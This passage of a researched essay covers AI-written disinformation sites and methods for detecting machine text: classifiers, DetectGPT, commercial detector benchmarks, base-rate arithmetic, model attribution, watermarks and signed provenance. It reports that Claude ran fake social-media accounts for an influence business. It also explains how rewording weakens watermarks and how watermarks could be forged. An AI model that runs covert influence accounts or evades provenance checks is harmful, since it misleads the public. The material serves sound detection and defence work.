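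The Decoder also reports that the count had doubled within a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Doubling to about 3,000 in a year means an average of 125 new sites a month, so the pace at the end was two to four times the year's average. The sites may have begun to multiply faster, or the new software may have found older ones that the analysts had missed. NewsGuard and Pangram both sell services that become more valuable as the problem grows, but that alone doesn't make the count wrong.

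A site can meet NewsGuard's conditions without publishing anything false, so the total is not a count of fake news sites. Many of the sites do publish false claims about brands, health and politicians. The sites seem to get most of their income from automated advertising, which places well-known brands' ads regardless of a site's quality. Like the sites in Veles, they need readers to earn anything, but NewsGuard's count includes no audience figures.

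### Output and reach

The Internet Research Agency's work before the 2016 election suggests that output is a poor guide to reach. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the agency at its height had a staff of 400 and published almost 1,000 items a week through 470 pages, accounts and groups. It reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook. DC Weekly averaged about 660 articles a week in 2023. The volumes are similar, though an article is different from a meme. Only the agency, however, had spent years building pages that people followed.

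AI companies have reported similar findings from their own investigations of misuse. In April 2025 Anthropic described a business that sold political influence to clients and used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media accounts. Claude wrote the accounts' comments and decided when they should like or share other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral. That June, OpenAI's investigators said the operations they had recently disrupted had mostly failed to reach large audiences of real people. These reports leave out operations that avoid monitored services, which may include the most successful ones. AI companies also can judge an operation's audience only by counting likes and followers on other companies' platforms.

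A large volume of propaganda could matter even with a small audience if the same people see the same claim repeatedly. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* points to the "illusory truth effect", people's tendency to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before. Posts reworded by a model could exploit this tendency less conspicuously than exact copies, but propagandists would still have to reach the same readers each time.

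The doubters have so far been right that readers are scarcer than articles, but less right to treat the costs of producing and delivering text as separate. In 2021, CSET advised defenders to go after the fake accounts and sites that carry propaganda instead of trying to establish who wrote it. The BBC and Clemson did expose one such site, DC Weekly, but within months several sites that worked in the same way had appeared under the names of other American cities. A convincing news site needs a constant supply of articles. Language models can provide them, so the owners can replace an exposed site much more cheaply than before.

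## Telling machine-written text from human text

If platforms could reliably recognise machine-written text, they could find sites like DC Weekly without waiting for journalists to expose them. Detectors in 2019 worked well mainly on text from models whose output they had been trained on. The best detectors in 2026 catch nearly all undisguised text from current models and very rarely flag human text. They still can't distinguish true statements from false ones, a limitation Schuster and colleagues showed with Grover. The reliability of a flag also depends on how common machine-written text is and how many texts by the same author are available.

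### Word counts, probabilities and fine-tuning

Solaiman and colleagues describe three kinds of detector: simple classifiers, probability tests and fine-tuned classifiers.

OpenAI built a simple classifier to detect GPT-2's output by counting single words and pairs of neighbouring words, giving more weight to those found in few texts. It learned from labelled examples how strongly each word or pair indicated machine writing, then added up the evidence in each new text. On unrestricted samples, it was right 88% of the time for the smallest GPT-2 but only 74% for the largest, whose choice of words was closer to people's. Top-k sampling, which limits the model to the k most likely next tokens, made detection much easier. With k = 40, accuracy was 97% for the smallest model and 93% for the largest.

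A probability test needs no labelled examples. It runs the text through a language model and flags it if the model assigns it a suspiciously high probability. With the full GPT-2, this test was right 83–85% of the time on top-k samples, which was worse than counting words.

Fine-tuned classifiers include Grover's detector and OpenAI's RoBERTa detector, which was about 95% accurate on the full GPT-2's text. The RoBERTa detector needed about 70 English words to exceed 90% accuracy. Its accuracy also depended on the samples used to train it. A version trained on nucleus samples was 94–96% accurate on all three sampling methods, but one trained on top-k samples failed completely on unrestricted samples. OpenAI considered 95% accuracy too low for a detector to be used alone, and wanted platforms to combine it with human judgment and information about accounts.

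### Colouring words by rank

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) turned the probability test into a visual aid. At each point in a text, a language model ranks every word in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. GLTR colours the actual word green if it ranks in the top 10, yellow if it is in the top 100, red if it is in the top 1,000, and purple otherwise. GPT-2's story about unicorns in the Andes was almost entirely green and yellow, with no purple words. In the researchers' comparison, human texts used words from outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as machine-written ones.

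Thirty-five students in a university course on language processing tried the tool. They judged five texts without the colours, took a short tutorial, then judged five more with the colours. Their accuracy rose from 54% to 72%.

The tool probably helped, but the test overstates how much. Three of every five texts were machine-written, so a student who called everything fake would have scored 60%. The students always saw the colours in the second round, after some practice. The GPT-2 texts also used a temperature of 0.7, which favours the likely words that GLTR highlights. Gehrmann and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on this bias. A program could choose unlikely words more often, but its text would become less coherent and people might notice.

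### Why text that fools people is easier for programs to catch

Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues measured this trade-off in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019). They sampled text from the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 in three ways and fine-tuned a BERT detector for each method, using up to 250,000 machine-written excerpts and as many human ones. They also tested university students, who had gone through ten examples together beforehand. The table shows accuracy on excerpts of 192 tokens, where guessing would get 50%.

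| Sampling method | BERT detector | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 88% | 64% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.96 | 81% | 77% |
| Unrestricted | 79% | 71% |

People look for mistakes in meaning, such as a contradiction or a sudden change of subject. Top-k sampling prevents many of these because it never picks a very unlikely word, but as a result it uses common words too often. When GPT-2 wrote without a human-written opening, the 500 most common tokens made up as much as 80% of the first tokens it chose with top-k sampling. In human text, it took at least 1,100 tokens to reach that share. Readers don't notice this shift in frequencies, but a program trained on thousands of examples detects it. An odd word that makes a reader suspicious is much weaker evidence for the program, since people use odd words too.

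The trade-off is clear only for top-k sampling. The detectors did about equally well on nucleus and unrestricted samples, and the students found nucleus samples no harder to identify than unrestricted ones. The students saw only 50 excerpts of each kind, so small differences in their scores mean little.

Practice helped people a good deal. Untrained workers on Mechanical Turk were right about half the time, while the best students reached 85% or more. Longer excerpts helped both people and detection programs. The programs' accuracy on nucleus and unrestricted samples rose from about 55% for the shortest excerpts to 81% for the longest. With top-k text, they could exceed 80% accuracy from 16 tokens.

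Ippolito and colleagues also tried to repeat one of GLTR's results. Gehrmann and colleagues had trained a simple classifier on the share of words in each colour, and it ranked a machine-written text above a human one 87% of the time. In the new test the figure was only 52–56%. The likely reason is that the human texts in the GLTR test were children's books, news articles and scientific abstracts, whereas Ippolito and colleagues used web pages like those GPT-2 had trained on. The original classifier may have been detecting differences in genre as much as differences between human and machine writing.

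### Text from an unfamiliar source

In *Real or Fake?* (2019), Bakhtin, Gross and colleagues at Facebook tested how well detectors work on text unlike their training examples. They trained language models on novels, news or Wikipedia and had them fill in 20 or 40 tokens of a 160-token passage. Detectors then had to distinguish these passages from the originals. The table shows the detectors' accuracy in per cent.

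| Detector trained on | Tested on novels | Tested on news | Tested on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 91.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
| News | 60.6 | 88.4 | 65.5 |
| Wikipedia | 70.9 | 73.6 | 76.4 |
| All three | 90.4 | 88.5 | 80.9 |

A detector trained on novels was little better than guessing on Wikipedia articles. Changing the generator's architecture reduced accuracy less. A detector trained on text from a transformer was 88% accurate on transformer text and 87% on text from a different type of network.

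Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that their detectors had learned what machine-written text looks like, not what human text looks like. When they gave a detector blocks of random words, it rated them as more human than real writing. Such a detector can miss text from a new generator that has different patterns. Training on all three sources largely solved the problem for those sources, and commercial detectors later did the same on a much larger scale. In a follow-up, *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (2020), Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues concluded that detection works if the detector's makers have the generator's training data, and "guardedly" that it works if they don't.

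### DetectGPT and the curvature test

A probability test can't become too attached to its training examples, since it has none. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, made such tests much more accurate by comparing a text with slightly altered versions of itself:

1. A second model, which fills gaps in text, replaces random two-word stretches until it has covered about 15% of the words. It does this up to 100 times, starting from the original each time.
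2. The language model suspected of writing the text computes the log-probability of the original, log p(x), and of each altered version, log p(x̃).
3. The program subtracts the average for the altered versions from the figure for the original:

d = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

4. It divides d by the standard deviation of the altered versions' log-probabilities and flags the text if the result is above a cut-off.

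Suppose the original scores −300 and three altered versions score −312, −309 and −315. Their average is −312, so d, the gap between the original's score and that average, is 12. The model scored the original wording clearly higher, which suggests that it wrote the text. If a person's text scores −340 and the altered versions score −338, −343 and −339, d is zero. People don't choose words by the model's probabilities, so a change is about as likely to raise the score as to lower it.

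The method's name for this property, curvature, comes from picturing log-probability as the height of a landscape. For a function f of one variable and a small step h,

f(x) − [f(x + h) + f(x − h)] / 2 ≈ −h² f″(x) / 2

Like d, the left side is the height at x minus the average height on either side of x. It is positive where the curve bends downwards, as at the top of a hill. Machine-written text tends to lie near such a hilltop.

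DetectGPT gave news articles by GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, a higher score than human-written ones 95% of the time, compared with 81% for the best earlier probability test. On another collection of texts, it scored only 79% for the same model. DetectGPT also needs the suspected model's probabilities, which ChatGPT did not provide, though Mireshghallah and colleagues found that a small open model's probabilities can be used instead. It is slow because it scores 100 altered versions of every text. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) avoids this by using the probabilities at each token.

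### A shared test

By 2024 several companies advertised detectors with 99% accuracy, usually measured on their own data. In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) compared 12 detectors on text from 11 models in eight genres, including news and reviews. They set each detector to wrongly flag 5% of human texts, then measured what percentage of machine-written texts it caught. The table shows four detectors: OpenAI's larger RoBERTa detector from 2019, a probability test called Binoculars, and two commercial products. Mistral in the table is the version without chat training.

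| Detector | GPT-2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Mistral | All 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | 96.3 | 53.7 | 33.8 | 47.6 | 56.7 |
| Binoculars | 68.9 | 99.6 | 91.9 | 62.3 | 79.6 |
| GPTZero | 38.8 | 99.4 | 97.1 | 28.9 | 66.5 |
| Originality.ai | 99.1 | 98.2 | 89.9 | 71.0 | 85.0 |

Dugan and colleagues found that detectors could reach their advertised accuracies, but often only with a high false positive rate. ZeroGPT wrongly flagged at least 16.9% of human texts at every setting they tried. Changing the sampling settings of the model that generated the text could also take a detector from perfect accuracy to almost complete failure. Dugan and colleagues opposed any use of detectors to punish people.

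### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Today's leading detectors are fine-tuned classifiers with much more varied training. According to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), GPTZero is trained on large collections of text by people and by many models. Pangram pairs each human text with a closely matched machine-written one, so that its detector can't rely on differences in subject or length. Pangram also searches for human texts that are easily mistaken for machine-written ones and adds them to the training data, which reduces false alarms.

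Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an older open one, a RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2's output. Their 1,992 human texts all dated from before 2020, and four models of 2025 wrote matching versions. These are some of the false positive rates:

| Human-written text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Older RoBERTa |
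|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 0.50% | 2.38% | 1.70% | 30.6% |
| Restaurant reviews | 0.75% | 1.00% | 2.18% | 51.8% |
| News | 0.08% | 1.00% | 0.26% | 77.8% |
| Novels | 0.00% | 0.45% | 0.25% | 53.2% |

Pangram missed at most 2% of machine-written texts in any genre, Originality.ai at most 5% and GPTZero at most 7%. Jabarian and Imas chose the cut-off that worked best for each genre on these same texts, so the detectors could make more errors on other texts. Only Pangram remained dependable on passages under 50 words, and the Amazon reviews averaged only 80 words.

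In June 2026 Epoch AI tested newer versions of three detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, on 495 human-written passages of about 500 words, all published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as machine-written, while Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. None of the three missed more than two of 297 passages that current models had written from a simple request. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also found Originality.ai prone to flagging human text as machine-written.

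General-purpose models can now detect machine-written text as well. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, used a simple prompt to ask Google's Gemini 4 Carbon who had written a given text. Of 9,687 human texts in English, it wrongly flagged one and Pangram flagged none. Each caught 97% of fully machine-written texts. One of the paper's authors works at Pangram, but the result agrees with Epoch AI's. Even with no errors in a sample this size, Pangram's true false positive rate could be as high as about 0.03%.

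The human texts in these tests are mostly old, so that researchers can be sure people wrote them, but the detectors may have seen them in training. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), for example, reports no false alarms from Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts, but those texts came from the public RAID collection. Desai and colleagues therefore also tried news articles published after the models came out. Of the 812 articles that Pangram classified as human, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% as machine-written. Nobody can say which detector was right, because newspapers now use language models.

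Detectors disagree more on everyday text than their benchmark scores suggest. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled machine-written and 500 that it had labelled human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labelled machine-written and GPTZero labelled human.

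Detection is hard partly because many texts are neither wholly human nor wholly machine-written. Some benchmarks count a human text as machine-written if a model has changed 2% of its words, whereas Pangram ignores light editing. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) argues that false positives remain a major problem because even Pangram's rate is high under some definitions of machine-written text. Before a review site could say how often its detector is wrong, it would need to decide whether it objects to a chatbot correcting a customer's spelling.

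Rewording a text also makes detectors less reliable. *Commercial AI text detectors lack robustness for high stakes environments* (2026), from the University of Florida institute FICS, concludes that commercial detectors are too unreliable to decide cases that could end someone's career.

### Wrongly accused writers

A test that flags predictable wording is likely to flag people who use common words and simple sentences, as many do when writing in a second language. Dugan and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Liang and others that detectors were biased against non-native writers of English.

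Newer evidence on false alarms is more reassuring. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. About half predate ChatGPT, so any flag on those is almost certainly a mistake. GPTZero, which gave the researchers free access, wrongly flagged at least one essay by 0.8% of the pre-ChatGPT applicants, and Pangram by 0.3%. False alarms were no more common among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. But the programme was competitive, so these applicants probably wrote better English than many second-language writers.

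Each applicant submitted at least five essays, any of which could lead to a false accusation. If the mistakes were independent, a false accusation rate of 0.8% per applicant would mean about 0.16% per essay. The rate rose tenfold when Isley and colleagues also counted essays that GPTZero had labeled "mixed" or classified with lower confidence.

*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) raises a similar concern about autistic writers. But it used OpenAI's detector from 2019, which has high error rates on many kinds of human writing, so the paper's results may not apply to current products.

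People would still come under suspicion if no one used detectors. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had labelled as machine-written. About a third of the essays the officers thought were probably machine-written were ones GPTZero had labelled as human. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers allowed for the essays' quality and whether GPTZero had flagged them.

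### Is there a limit?

Language models learn by imitating human text, so one might expect detection to become impossible as they improve. Suppose a detector flags a share M of machine-written texts and a share H of human ones. Mathematicians call the largest difference M − H that any detector could achieve the total variation distance, TV, between the two kinds of text. With equal numbers of each,

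accuracy = [M + (1 − H)] / 2 ≤ (1 + TV) / 2

If machines and people produced every possible text with the same probability, the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions would be zero, and no detector could do better than chance. Mitchell and colleagues cite a proof by Sadasivan and others that TV sets a similar limit on how well a detector can rank texts.

The proof doesn't show that the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is shrinking. DetectGPT still did well on the largest public models of its time, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that bigger models may not be much closer to human writing. One reason is that developers now train chatbots not only to imitate people but also to give answers that people rate highly, which can produce a recognisable style. The RAID results fit this explanation, since detectors caught the chat versions of models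 more easily than the versions without chat training. Developers could still aim for more human-sounding text, so detectors' current success may not last.

Having many texts from the same source also helps, provided that the total variation distance (TV) between machine and human text is above zero. A detector that flags 60% of machine-written texts and 50% of human ones would be right only 55% of the time on a single text. Given 100 texts by one author, it would flag about 60 if the author is a machine and about 50 if not, so a cutoff of 55 would identify the author correctly about 84% of the time. With 400 texts, the expected counts are 240 and 200, and a cutoff of 220 would be right about 98% of the time. This works only if the same author wrote all the texts and the detector's mistakes are independent.

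### A million reviews

A review site judging one text at a time can't benefit from this, and because fakes are rare, a large share of the reviews it flags can be human-written. Suppose that 5% of a million reviews are machine-written and that a detector is right 95% of the time on each kind. It catches 47,500 of the 50,000 machine-written reviews but also flags 47,500 of the 950,000 human ones, so half its flags are wrong.

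Catching more of the machine-written reviews would barely improve this, because the detector already catches nearly all of them. A lower false positive rate makes a large difference:

| False positive rate | Machine-written reviews flagged | Human reviews flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47,500 | 47,500 | 50% |
| 1% | 47,500 | 9,500 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 47,500 | 4,750 | 91% |
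| 0.01% | 47,500 | 95 | 99.8% |

A detector's false positive rate has to be well below the share of reviews that are machine-written, or many of its flags will be wrong. If that share were 0.5%, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.5% would be wrong in about half of its flags, even if it caught every machine-written review.

Jabarian and Imas measured a false positive rate of 0.5% for Pangram on Amazon reviews. At that rate, about 145 of the 909 front-page reviews that Pangram flagged would be false alarms. The true number may be smaller, because their test used a very loose cut-off.

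### Many posts from one account

With a near-zero false positive rate, even a detector that misses almost everything is useful, as the Middlebury researchers found when they tested Grover.

Suppose a detector catches 2% of an operation's posts and wrongly flags 0.01% of human ones. Among accounts with 500 posts each, a machine-run account would average ten flags and an honest one 0.05. If the platform investigated every account with three or more flags, it would find 99.7% of the machine-run accounts and wrongly investigate only about one honest account in 50,000. If the false positive rate were 5%, an honest account would average 25 flags, so a few flags would no longer suggest that an account was machine-run.

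The calculation again assumes that false alarms are independent. But a person whose style triggers one false alarm will probably trigger more, so some honest accounts would collect several flags. A platform could check for this by running the detector on the account's posts from before 2020, if it has any. Large platforms would need such checks even if false alarms were independent, because with a million honest accounts of this size, one mistake in 50,000 would put 20 innocent people under investigation.

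### Information about the account

Platforms also have metadata, which doesn't depend on the wording of a text. Solaiman and colleagues give as examples how long someone took to write a text, how many accounts share an internet address, and who is connected to whom. Other researchers have used time zones, devices and patterns of deleted posts to identify automated accounts. Platforms were using such metadata against spam and propaganda long before language models could write well, and it works whether a person or a program wrote the text.

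Metadata also makes text detectors more reliable by narrowing the search. Suppose a review site first picks out accounts that share an address and post in bursts, and that half of their reviews are machine-written. Among these reviews, 95% of the detector's flags would be correct, compared with half across the whole site.

However, most of this information is available only to the platform. Someone reading a review or an unfamiliar news site sees little more than the text, and outside researchers depend on what platforms choose to share. Metadata can also implicate the wrong people, since students in a hall of residence or colleagues in an office may share an internet address.

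## Tracing text to the model that wrote it: attribution, watermarks and labelling laws

Honest writers use language models too, so investigators need to know more than whether a machine wrote a text. Knowing which model wrote it can lead them to the company that runs it, which may be able to identify the customer. Some researchers try to recognise models by their style, which they call attribution. Others want developers to mark or record a text's origin, or provenance, as the model generates it.

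Research on both attribution and watermarking grew out of the early fears about misuse. *Authorship Attribution for Neural Text Generation* (Uchendu, Le and colleagues, 2020) gave phishing by chatbots and disinformation as reasons for studying attribution. *TURINGBENCH* (Uchendu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) named fake news, fake reviews and spam, and cited the experiments by Adelani and colleagues and by Das and Verma. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) listed social engineering, election manipulation and fake news before cheating on schoolwork. Recent papers have added other worries. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) mentions academic misconduct, cyberattacks and "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on another model's output. *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) is partly a response to sham books that harm real authors.

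### Recognising a model by its style

For a 2020 paper, Uchendu and colleagues collected 1,066 news articles, mostly about politics, and had eight language models write an article from each headline. They counted the journalists together as a ninth author. The researchers set three tasks: to decide whether two texts had the same author, whether a person or a machine had written a text, and which of the nine authors had written it.

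On the last task, the best program was a random forest, which takes a vote among many simple decision trees. It used measures such as readability and the frequency of words like "the", and reached an average F1 score of 0.90. It made no mistakes about two of the models, CTRL and XLM, but scored only 0.75 on a Facebook model called FAIR and 0.79 on GPT-2. Across all 13 programs in the test, the hardest authors to identify were the journalists, with an average of 0.54, and Grover, with 0.55, possibly because Grover was trained on text from news sites.

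Some of the models were easy to recognise by the length of their articles or sentences. CTRL's articles averaged 530 words and GPT-2's 199. XLM's sentences averaged more than 100 words, compared with 16 for the journalists' sentences. Word count and sentence length were among the most informative measures, so part of the 0.90 reflects differences that a user could change with another length setting or a little editing.

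Matching two texts is closer to what a platform needs when it suspects that several accounts belong to one operation. The best program scored 0.98 when half the pairs had the same author, but 0.79 when only one pair in nine did. Matching pairs would be much rarer on a real platform. A match would also show only that two accounts used the same model, and millions of unconnected people may use that model.

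TuringBench, the 2021 benchmark, had 20 "authors", with human journalists counted as one and 19 text generators as the rest, including five versions of GPT-2 and three of Grover. A fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier named the right author 82% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. A random forest that used word frequencies was right 61% of the time. Uchendu and colleagues did not publish attribution scores for each model, so it is unclear how many of the errors came from confusing versions of the same model. In separate tests of distinguishing each model's text from human text, a newer FAIR model and GPT-3 were the hardest to detect, with average F1 scores of 0.49 and 0.55 across five detectors.

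Attribution seems to have become easier for chatbots from different companies, although the TuringBench team expected it to get harder as models improved. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 answers each from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, and it identified the source of new answers 97.1% of the time. Shuffling the words in each answer hardly reduced the classifier's accuracy, which means that much of the evidence is in which words a model uses. Chat training may strengthen these patterns, since accuracy among four open models was 96% for the chat versions and 87% for the versions without chat training.

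Models from the same family are much harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues' classifier was right 60% of the time on four sizes of the Qwen model, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of Llama models and were right 61–72% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. This difficulty matters less to an investigator who only wants to know which company to ask.

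Sampling settings also leave traces. Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Configurations of Neural Text Generation Models*, found that a program could infer these settings from the text alone. The traces were faint in the chat model that Sun and colleagues tested, where a classifier picked the right temperature out of five only 38% of the time. This probably helps attribution, since it suggests that changing the temperature does little to disguise a chatbot.

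Rewording lowers accuracy more, though the two recent studies disagree about how much. Sun and colleagues still got over 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the answers. Modarres and colleagues' accuracy on eight model families fell from 81% to 72% after a full paraphrase, and to 56% when they also removed formatting, capitals and punctuation. Guessing would get 12.5%. They used a simpler classifier and fewer than 800 answers per model, which may explain the lower figures.

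A more ordinary problem is that companies release new versions of their models every few months. Ko and colleagues built a program called ATLAS to handle this. For each of five model families, they adapted a small open model until it predicted that family's text well. ATLAS scores a new text with all five adapted models and picks the family whose model gives it the highest probability, with a limit on how much any single token can count. Yao and colleagues had compared two networks in much the same way to catch fake Yelp reviews. Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS on the oldest of four versions in each family. The table shows its accuracy in per cent; guessing would get 20%.

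| Texts in the test | ATLAS | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Same model versions and kinds of text as in training | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| New kinds of text | 98.0 | 95.3 |
| New model versions | 84.3 | 72.0 |
| Both new | 74.3 | 65.3 |

A program that names the wrong model family a quarter of the time can help an investigator decide where to start looking, but it can't justify an accusation. It can also name only the families it was trained on. When Ko and colleagues trained it on just GPT, Claude and Gemini and gave it text by other companies' models, it attributed 85% of Kimi K2.6's texts to Claude and 91% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to GPT. It could have rejected all three families but almost never did, so an investigator who trusted it would usually have suspected the wrong company. Kimi and DeepSeek may have learned from Claude's and GPT's output, though Ko and colleagues don't claim that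 they did.

### Green and red words

Attribution relies on habits that a model happens to have. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds on purpose, so a checker knows exactly what to look for. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' method, the program does the following for each new token:

1. The model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
2. The program puts the previous token and a key, which can be secret, through a hash function. This produces a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
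3. The program uses that number to split the vocabulary into a "green" list, containing a share γ of the tokens, and a "red" list.
4. It adds a constant δ to the raw score of every green token, turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token.

With δ = 2, each green token's probability is multiplied by about 7.4 before the program rescales the total to 1. Here is the effect on the earlier soup example, if "hot", "salty" and "purple" happen to be green:

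| Next word | List | Model's probability | With the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | red | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| hot | green | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| cold | red | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| salty | green | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| purple | green | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The chance of a green word rises from 35% to 80%. The odd word "purple" also becomes more likely, which is how the method lowers the quality of the text. The lists would be different after a different word, so a reader sees no pattern.

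The watermark has little effect where the next token is almost certain. If the model gives "Obama" a probability of 0.999 after "Barack", the program will still choose it over 99% of the time, even when it is red. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' first version banned red tokens, so it could have made the name impossible to write.

To check a text, someone with the key recreates the lists and counts the green tokens, without needing the model. A writer who knows nothing about the lists should hit green tokens in a share γ of cases. The test measures how far the count exceeds that:

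z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here g is the number of green tokens, T is the length of the text in tokens, and the bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation expected by chance. Suppose that 130 of 200 tokens are green and γ is 0.5. Chance would give 100, so

z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z is above 4, which should wrongly flag about three unmarked texts in 100,000. They tested the method on 500 texts of 200 tokens each from a small open model. The texts had 159.5 green tokens on average, which gives a z of about 8.4, and 98.4% of them were flagged. Most of the texts it missed were highly predictable, typically passages that the model had memorised from its training data.

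Among the 950,000 human-written reviews in the earlier example, the watermark test would flag about 29, or nearly 300 if the site tried ten providers' keys in turn. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.5% would flag 4,750. The watermark test's false positive rate can be calculated without a representative sample of human writing. The calculation assumes that each token is independent evidence, which isn't true when a text repeats itself. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a long article about Barack Obama could collect many green tokens by accident. Counting each pair of tokens only once mostly solves this.

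### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind announced a text watermark for its Gemini chatbot in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024). Dathathri, See and colleagues described the method, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* that October, and Google released the code (Axios, *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*, 2024).

SynthID-Text changes how words are drawn from the model's probabilities, but not the probabilities themselves. *MirrorMark* (2026) explains the procedure, which resembles a knockout tournament. A key and the preceding tokens, usually four of them, give every word a random-looking value for each round, and the word with the higher value wins each match. Suppose the program draws "good", "hot", "good" and "cold" as candidates to follow "The soup was". In the first round, "hot" and "cold" each beat a "good". In the second round, the words get new values,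 "cold" beats "hot", and the program writes "cold". A checker with the key recomputes the values and tests whether the words in a text have higher ones than chance would produce.

This looks as if it should distort the model's choices, but on average it doesn't. Take one round with two candidates and a word of probability p. The word wins if both candidates are that word, which has probability p². It also wins half the time when exactly one of them is, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Its total chance of winning is

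p² + ½ × 2p(1 − p) = p

which is what the model gave it. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the theorem that extends this to any number of rounds. The green list has no such property. If the only choices are "good" at 0.9 and "hot" at 0.1, and exactly one of them is green, then with δ = 2 "good" comes up only 77% of the time on average.

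Google tested whether its SynthID-Text watermark affected quality, using about 20 million live Gemini responses. According to *Watermarking* (2026), user feedback showed no statistically significant decline. Nature Asia reports that the watermark took very little extra computing power, and that SynthID-Text has a second mode that makes the watermark easier to detect but slightly lowers quality. The test is good evidence that a large company can watermark its chatbot's text without annoying customers, but it did not examine whether anyone could trace scams or propaganda.

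SynthID-Text's designers also proposed a detector trained on examples of watermarked and unwatermarked text. *TextSeal* (2026) avoids this kind of detector because its error rate depends on the training examples, and a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation. It instead uses a z-score like the one Kirchenbauer and colleagues used.

### Searching the provider's logs

A provider can also keep a copy of everything its models write and search it when someone reports a suspicious text. Exact copies are easy to find. To find reworded ones, the provider can convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and search for the closest matches. Rewording affects this search less than it affects a watermark, because the meaning stays roughly the same. A match also gives the provider a date and a customer's account, whereas an ordinary watermark identifies only the holder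 of the key.

To make this work, the provider has to store a great deal of private text, and only the provider can search it. In a log of billions of answers, a short review such as "Great food and friendly staff" will match something by chance. A text can also match because a customer pasted it in and asked the chatbot to correct it, even though a person wrote the original.

### Signed records

A digital signature gives firmer proof of origin. The software that creates a file computes a short fingerprint of the contents, signs it with a secret key and attaches a record of which program made the file and when. Anyone with the matching public key can check the record, and the check fails if even one character has changed. The industry standard C2PA works this way and is best known for its use with photographs and video.

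A signed record of a text's origin is attached to the file, so it is lost when someone copies a paragraph into a review form. A missing record therefore proves nothing. Signatures are better suited to honest publishers who want to show that a text is theirs. They also suit email, where the signature can be sent with the message, as in the sender checks that Heiding and Lermen recommend.

### Short texts, rewording and forgery

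A watermark test needs a reasonable number of tokens. The next table assumes that 80% of the tokens in a watermarked text are green, as in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiment, and that γ is 0.5.

| Length in tokens | Green tokens needed for z above 4 | Marked texts that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 23 | 10% |
| 50 | 40 | 58% |
| 100 | 71 | 99% |
| 200 | 129 | nearly 100% |

An average-length Amazon review has around 100 tokens, just about enough for the test to work. The Internet Research Agency required comments of at least 200 characters, or about 50 tokens in English, so the test would miss many of those comments. But a platform can add up the green-token counts for a whole account. Ten such comments would have about 400 green tokens out of 500, for a z-score of 13.4.

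Rewording weakens the pattern because each changed token affects its own colour and the list for the next token. Suppose a marked text of 200 tokens has 160 green ones before rewording, and rewording disturbs half of its pairs of neighbouring tokens. About 80 of the 100 undisturbed tokens will still be green, and about 50 of the other 100 will be green by chance. The total falls to 130 and z falls from 8.5 to 4.2, barely above the cut-off. A text half as long would fall to 3.0 and pass as unmarked. SynthID-Text has the same weakness, according to *Watermarking*.

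Because a watermark can survive small edits, it can also lead to false accusations. Someone could add or delete a "not" in a chatbot's accurate answer, as Schuster and colleagues did with news articles, and the watermark would still link the falsehood to the provider. Anyone who obtained the key, or worked out enough of the lists, could write a watermarked text from scratch. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* proposes using more than one watermark so that a checker can also detect tampering.

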